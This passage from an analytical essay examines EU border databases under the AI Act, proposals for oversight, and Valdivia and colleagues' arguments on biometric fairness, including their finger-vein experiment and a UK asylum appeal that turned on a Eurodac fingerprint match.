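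Georgios Glouftsios, who studied the European Parliament's inquiry into Frontex's alleged part in illegal pushbacks, made a related point at a workshop that Security Praxis reported on. He argued that information becomes evidence only when its audience finds it credible, so disclosure doesn't automatically lead to accountability. He added that exposing one thing can conceal others. The Frontex tender and PeDRA fit his first point quite well, but they are still successes for disclosure and a reason not to treat transparency as a distraction.

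### The AI Act and the border databases

Regulation could force agencies to check their systems whether or not the public understands them. But Article 83 of the AI Act, as the Commission proposed it in 2021, exempted AI components of the EU's large databases that were in use before a cut-off date, unless a later change in the databases' own laws significantly altered the components' design or purpose. Jones and colleagues criticised this exemption, as did 115 civil society organisations, which said in a statement that nobody had given a reasonable justification for it.

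The final law replaced the exemption with a deadline. Article 111(1) of the *Artificial intelligence act* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) gives AI components of these databases that enter service before 2 August 2027 until 31 December 2030 to comply. In the meantime, the Act's bans on certain practices apply to them, and evaluations of each database must take the Act's requirements into account. An annex to the Act also lists the two regulations behind the shared matching engine.

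In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as migration and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not change the rule for the border databases. The consolidated text quoted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* still has the 2030 deadline, as does the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

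The databases now get only five months longer to comply than other high-risk systems that public authorities already use, which have until 2 August 2030. The rules on redesigns differ more. If another existing system changes significantly after the main duties begin, those duties apply to it at once. Article 111(1) has no such clause for the databases, which matters because the EU keeps extending them.

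The public won't learn much even from full compliance with the Act. The Act requires a register of high-risk systems, but the entries for migration, asylum and border control go into a section that is open to supervisors and closed to the public. The Act may therefore make these systems more accountable to regulators without making them any easier for travellers, asylum seekers or researchers to understand.

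### Aradau's proposals

Aradau wants the EU to change who judges these systems, and when. According to CORDIS, her assemblies of experts and citizens would include people with direct experience of borders and of having their data collected. A former asylum seeker could describe what happens when a record is wrong or outdated, which a tender document won't include.

The proposal solves the timing problem only if the assemblies meet early. The EU adopted the law for the shared matching engine in May 2019 and signed the contract eleven months later. An assembly that met after the signing could have improved the engine, but the EU had already decided to build it. CORDIS gives no details about who would convene the assemblies or whether an agency would have to follow their advice. If an agency could ignore the advice, the assemblies' reports might just become more public documents.

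Aradau also asks the EU to consider the resources that digital systems require. A contract's price leaves out the hours that border guards spend on registration and that lawyers spend finding out which database holds a client's fingerprints. Estimating this work before approving a system would make it easier to compare the system with alternatives, including not building it.

Her last proposal is better oversight of how EU agencies deal with companies. This is the easiest of the three to act on, because overseers don't need everything to be public. Auditors or a parliamentary committee could read in confidence the signed contracts, the losing bids and the reasons for price increases, then report what the extra €70 million for the EES paid for.

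## Why fairer biometrics would not settle the matter

An audit could also check whether the biometric software in these databases makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Researchers in algorithmic fairness measure such differences and try to reduce them. Valdivia, Corbera Serrajòrdia and Swianiewicz (2022) argue in *There is an elephant in the room* that algorithmic fairness is the wrong remedy at a border. They try to prove that no biometric system can be fair by every common definition, and they argue that an unbiased system would still help governments turn people away. The second argument, which is political, is much stronger and doesn't depend on the proof.

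### How a biometric system makes mistakes

Biometric software compares two samples, such as two fingerprints, by turning each into numbers and calculating how similar they are. If the score is above a chosen decision threshold, the software classifies them as a match. Engineers call two samples from one person a "genuine" pair and two samples from different people an "impostor" pair, even when nobody is pretending to be someone else. Valdivia and colleagues object that the word "impostor" presupposes deception.

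A false match happens when the system accepts an impostor pair, and a false non-match when it rejects a genuine one. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. On a phone, a false non-match means typing in a code. In Eurodac, a false match could tie an asylum seeker to a country they have never visited. (Eurodac searches a whole database instead of checking one pair, but the same two errors can occur.)

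### Three definitions of fairness

Valdivia and colleagues take three criteria from research on machine learning. Each compares two groups, such as women and men:

- **Equalised odds:** the system accepts the same share of genuine pairs in both groups, and the same share of impostor pairs.
- **Statistical parity:** the system accepts the same share of all pairs in both groups.
- **Predictive parity:** the same share of accepted pairs is genuine in both groups, so a match is equally trustworthy.

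The proof that these conflict uses Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the share of a group's comparisons that are genuine pairs, *T* the share of genuine pairs that the system accepts, and *A* the share of all pairs that it accepts. The share of accepted pairs that are genuine is then *T* × *p* ÷ *A*.

Suppose that equalised odds and statistical parity both hold, so that *T* and *A* are the same in the two groups. If *p* differs, the formula gives a different result for each group, so predictive parity fails. The only exception is when *T* is zero, in which case the system never recognises anyone.

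Here is an example of a system that treats two groups alike but meets different mixtures of pairs:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons that are genuine pairs | 50% | 10% |
| Genuine pairs accepted | 99% | 99% |
| Impostor pairs accepted | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All pairs accepted | 49.6% | 10.0% |
| Accepted pairs that are genuine | 99.9% | 99.1% |

Equalised odds holds exactly, predictive parity nearly holds, and statistical parity fails badly.

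### Will biometrics always be biased?

Valdivia and colleagues conclude that biometrics "are and will be always biased", although elsewhere in the article they say "generally". The proof doesn't support "always", because it shows that the three criteria conflict, not that error rates must differ between groups. In the example, both error rates are the same across groups.

Statistical parity, the criterion that fails, is also a strange one for a test of identity. To accept the same share of pairs in group 2 as in group 1, the system would have to accept 44% of group 2's impostor pairs. Even a perfect system would violate statistical parity, because it would accept 50% of pairs in group 1 and 10% in group 2. Valdivia and colleagues are therefore wrong to list a perfect system as an exception to their result.

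Researchers in biometrics usually ask for something closer to equalised odds. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020), in *Fairness in Biometrics*, call a system fair if all groups have about the same rates of false matches and false non-matches at a single threshold. They built an artificial example with three groups in which 0.1% of impostor pairs produced a false match and 0.3% of genuine pairs a false non-match, in every group. The example shows that this is mathematically possible, but not that anyone has achieved it with real people. An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, also recommends one threshold for everyone and error rates calculated separately for each group, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026).

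Later mathematical work supports both sides. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove a stronger conflict for the scores behind such decisions. When the groups' shares of positive cases (here, genuine pairs) differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three corresponding notions of fairness. They also show that passing any finite list of fairness tests can't certify that a system is fair, which is a problem for an agency that wants to buy a certified system. However, they show that each notion can hold by itself and that approximate fairness is possible.

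It therefore matters a lot how large a difference between groups is allowed. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that if people accept small differences, many models can have similar error rates across groups and approximate predictive parity at once, even when the groups differ moderately. The formulas that Valdivia and colleagues use also allow small differences. If genuine pairs made up 2% of one group's comparisons and 1% of the other's, the system in the example would accept 2.1% and 1.1% of pairs, and 95.3% and 90.9% of the accepted pairs would be genuine. All three criteria would hold to within five percentage points.

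### The finger-vein experiment

Valdivia and colleagues also ran an experiment in reply to *Demographic Bias* (Drozdowski, Prommegger and colleagues, 2020). That paper tested software that recognises people by the veins in their fingers, and found no significant differences in similarity scores between men and women or between age groups.

Valdivia and colleagues rightly answer that errors depend on where the threshold falls, which comparing averages can miss. Two groups can have almost the same average score while one has many more unusually high scores between different people, and those scores produce the false matches.

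Valdivia and colleagues wanted to rerun the tests on the same data, but they could get only one of the four datasets because the links to the others were broken. That dataset has 1,440 images of 60 people, of whom 60% are men and 90% are European. They ran four recognition systems on it (LBP, MC, PC and SIFT) and compared people up to 45 with older people, men with women, and Europeans with everyone else. In a 2021 preprint of the article, they had noted that governments had not used finger-vein systems for migration control.

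They used two thresholds. The strict one accepted 0.1% of impostor pairs, and the loose one accepted almost every pair, genuine or not. They called a system unfair if a difference exceeded 5%. Four systems and three ways of dividing people give twelve comparisons for each criterion:

| Criterion | Differences within 5% at the strict threshold | Differences within 5% at the loose threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
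| Equalised odds | 1 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Statistical parity | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Predictive parity | 11 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

These counts come from the article's tables, which its prose contradicts in places. At one point the prose reverses the results for the loose threshold. It also describes all the systems as consistently unfair, but MC met equalised odds on race at the strict threshold, and LBP and SIFT met all three criteria on race at the loose one. (That is no achievement, since a system that accepts everyone treats all groups alike.)

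For PC at the strict threshold, the gap in false matches between women and men was 421%. This must be a relative difference, meaning the rate for women was about five times the rate for men. Both rates were probably well below 1%, since the threshold let through only 0.1% of impostor pairs overall, but a fivefold difference could still matter in a database that makes millions of comparisons.

The finger-vein experiment is too small to show much about race. The non-European group had about six people: three East Asians and one person under each of three other labels. One label was "Mulatto", a word from Spanish colonial slavery, and Valdivia and colleagues rightly criticise the dataset for using it. With so few people, one person's bad scans could change the result for the whole group. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) guards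 against this by calling a system inequitable only if a group's error rate falls outside the range expected by chance, but the finger-vein experiment includes no such range.

The systems also performed much worse than in the original study. At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, LBP had an error rate of 16%, compared with 3.6% for Drozdowski and colleagues, who used a larger version of the same dataset. The other three had error rates of about 2%, compared with 0.2% to 0.8%. The differences between groups may therefore come partly from how Valdivia and colleagues set up the software.

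Another problem is that *p*, the share of genuine pairs, depends on which pairs testers choose to compare. Valdivia and colleagues say that it will differ between groups because most people in the dataset are European men. Suppose each person gives two images and the tester compares every image with every other image from the same group. Six people produce 66 pairs, of which six (9%) are genuine, while 54 people produce 5,778 pairs, of which 54 (under 1%) are genuine. A tester who wants equal shares can, however, leave out some of the larger group's impostor pairs.

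At the loose threshold, LBP and SIFT have identical gaps in predictive parity for gender (19.19%) and race (3.66%), even though they work in quite different ways. Both accept nearly every pair, so these gaps mostly reflect the mix of pairs the researchers tested.

There is better evidence of bias for faces than for fingerprints. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that one system's false match rate on real photographs was 2.5 times the median for Indian faces and 0.3 times the median for White faces. The rate for women was 2.5 times the rate for men. In *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition*, Godbole, Grosz and colleagues (2022) compared Black and White men and women in two fingerprint databases, one of them with 15,468 people. Differences between the groups shrank as the software became more accurate, and the small ones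 that remained probably came from a few poor-quality prints.

Bias has to be measured separately for each border system, and the result can change. Valdivia and colleagues accept that biometric systems are becoming "more accurate and fairer". They also note that fingerprint software makes more errors with children, which matters more now that Eurodac takes prints from the age of six.

### The political argument and the Dresden record

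Even if Eurodac made no errors, it would still match the man who landed in Italy and later applied for asylum in Germany, and Germany could still send him back under the Dublin rules. Making matches equally accurate for every group would not change those rules. Valdivia and colleagues argue that fairness "cannot distribute justice" where the purpose of a system is to discriminate.

Their example is an asylum appeal that the Upper Tribunal (2019) heard in Birmingham. The appellant, a young Kurdish man from Iraq, said that he was in danger because of a feud between his family's tribe and another. He said that unknown people had shot at a car he was in, injuring his cousin, and at the house where he lived. (Valdivia and colleagues write that someone set the house on fire, which isn't in the decision.)

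He said he had left Iraq in December 2017. The Home Office then produced a Eurodac result showing that someone with his identity had given fingerprints in Dresden on 22 March 2016. He denied it was him. The first judge looked at the photograph on the document, decided that it clearly showed him and called the evidence "unequivocal". She found that it made "his entire account unreliable". Eurodac didn't yet store photographs, so the picture presumably came from another record.

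The judge gave other reasons for disbelieving him, mainly that he knew very little about the feud that had supposedly made him flee. On appeal, his lawyer pointed out that he had dated none of the incidents in Iraq after March 2016, so they could have happened even if he was in Dresden that month. The Upper Tribunal judge agreed that the record didn't make the story impossible. He left open whether the record discredited the whole account, but he found the false date very significant and the other reasons sufficient, and dismissed the appeal.

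Valdivia and colleagues go too far when they say that the judge dismissed all the man's other evidence, but the case supports their main point. Eurodac exists to show which country should handle a claim, yet the Home Office used it here to attack the man's credibility. If the match was correct, a fairer algorithm would have made no difference to him.

If the match was wrong, accuracy mattered a great deal. The decision doesn't give Eurodac's false match rate, and the judge relied on her own view of a photograph. Kalantzi, in *Criminalisation at European Borders and the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that systems like Eurodac produce more mismatches for people with worn or damaged fingerprints, including many manual labourers and refugees. She warns that such errors can lead to wrongful detention or even deportation, but doesn't say how often this happens. *How to Do It Right* (2022)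 adds that people who can't give fingerprints sometimes face a greater risk of negative consequences than people who can. Someone in this position needs a system that makes fewer mistakes, whatever they think of the Dublin rules.

Valdivia and colleagues' political argument also assumes that the Dublin rules violate a fundamental right, the freedom of movement. Many governments would reject that premise. Human rights law protects the right to leave a country and to seek asylum, but it doesn't generally let people choose which country will hear their claim. A reader who thinks states may divide up asylum claims can accept everything Valdivia and colleagues say about fairness and still want a fair Eurodac.

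They also predict that fairer systems will make refusals and pushbacks look legitimate. They give no example of this happening, but the prediction is plausible. *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020), a survey of the field, mentions demands to stop using biometrics until developers have dealt with privacy and bias. A less biased system with better privacy protection would satisfy those demands without changing who can cross a border.

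### Galton's fingerprints and the French police files

Valdivia later pursued the argument through archival research with Martina Tazzioli. Their 2023 paper, *Datafication Genealogies beyond Algorithmic Fairness*, looks at how officials and scientists turned people into data before computers.

Valdivia and Tazzioli begin with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics. Galton drew on the work of William Herschel, a British official in India who took fingerprints to stop people from impersonating others. Galton recommended fingerprinting for the colonies because he considered the people there illiterate, deceitful and hard for Europeans to tell apart. Valdivia and Tazzioli see the same attitude when authorities today trust a migrant's fingerprints over the migrant's story.

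Galton also hoped that fingerprints would reveal a person's race. He collected prints from 2,082 people, including English, Welsh, Jewish, Black and Basque people, and sorted them by their loops and whorls. His motive was racist, but he found no pattern peculiar to any of these groups.

The second archive, in Nice, holds the files of the French police at the Italian border. A form from 1940 has spaces for a person's nationality, job, parents, place of residence and fingerprints, and for any documents showing that the person was a deserter or a political dissident. The files that Valdivia and Tazzioli found didn't classify people by race. But in 1938, as Jewish refugees tried to reach France, the government began to demand visas from Germans and Austrians, and later that year from Italians. British and Dutch citizens needed only a passport, and the Swiss only an identity card.

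People also found ways around the system. In 1966 the police reported that travellers were throwing their passports into the public toilet at the customs office, apparently because France couldn't send people back without them. The police considered closing the toilet but expected complaints.

Valdivia and Tazzioli conclude that datafication "intrinsically can never be fair", because of its roots in discrimination. This doesn't follow, because a practice that began for bad reasons can later serve other ends, and a dated record can help an asylum seeker prove when they applied. Valdivia and Tazzioli themselves warn against assuming a straight line from the colonies to the present, and say that not all datafication hides or justifies discrimination.

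Their narrower conclusion is that data about people's movements can't be free of discrimination while states use it to rank who may travel. Because this claim is about how states use the data now, it has to rest on present laws. The history is more useful for showing that removing bias from an algorithm won't necessarily stop a state from sorting refugees from welcome visitors, since the French police did so without an algorithm or a racial category.

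### Privacy, carbon and "criti-hype"

In her 2023 blog post *Smoke And Mirrors of the Eco-Politics of Biometrics at the Border*, Valdivia extended her criticism to other popular concerns. She borrowed the word "criti-hype" from the technology scholar Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that feeds on and adds to the hype around a technology. She feared that activists would soon ask for the carbon footprint of a fingerprint and end up campaigning for greener biometrics, while the Dublin rules kept blocking people. In her view, debates about privacy and algorithmic bias had already drawn attention away from freedom of movement. She wanted critics to focus on the laws that restrict movement and the right to asylum.

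Valdivia is too critical of privacy arguments. Privacy International invoked data protection law against Frontex's plan to monitor social media, and Frontex dropped the plan. An objection to how an agency handles data can sometimes stop a system that a general objection to borders would not.

Valdivia called questions about carbon "indisputably key", but thought that carbon estimates usually leave out most of a system's life. A fuller account would cover the mining of lithium, silicon and copper, the water that data centres use, and the dumps where old scanners pollute rivers and soil. It would also cover the miners, the people who label data, the security staff at data centres, the workers at the dumps, and the companies that profit.

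Her later research on the supply chains of artificial intelligence covers much of this ground. She warned against making environmental harm the main target of debates on borders, but her questions about labour and profit apply to AI well beyond those debates. Although a study of mines can leave out migrants altogether, the research is consistent with her warning as long as it doesn't end by calling for Eurodac to run on cleaner electricity.
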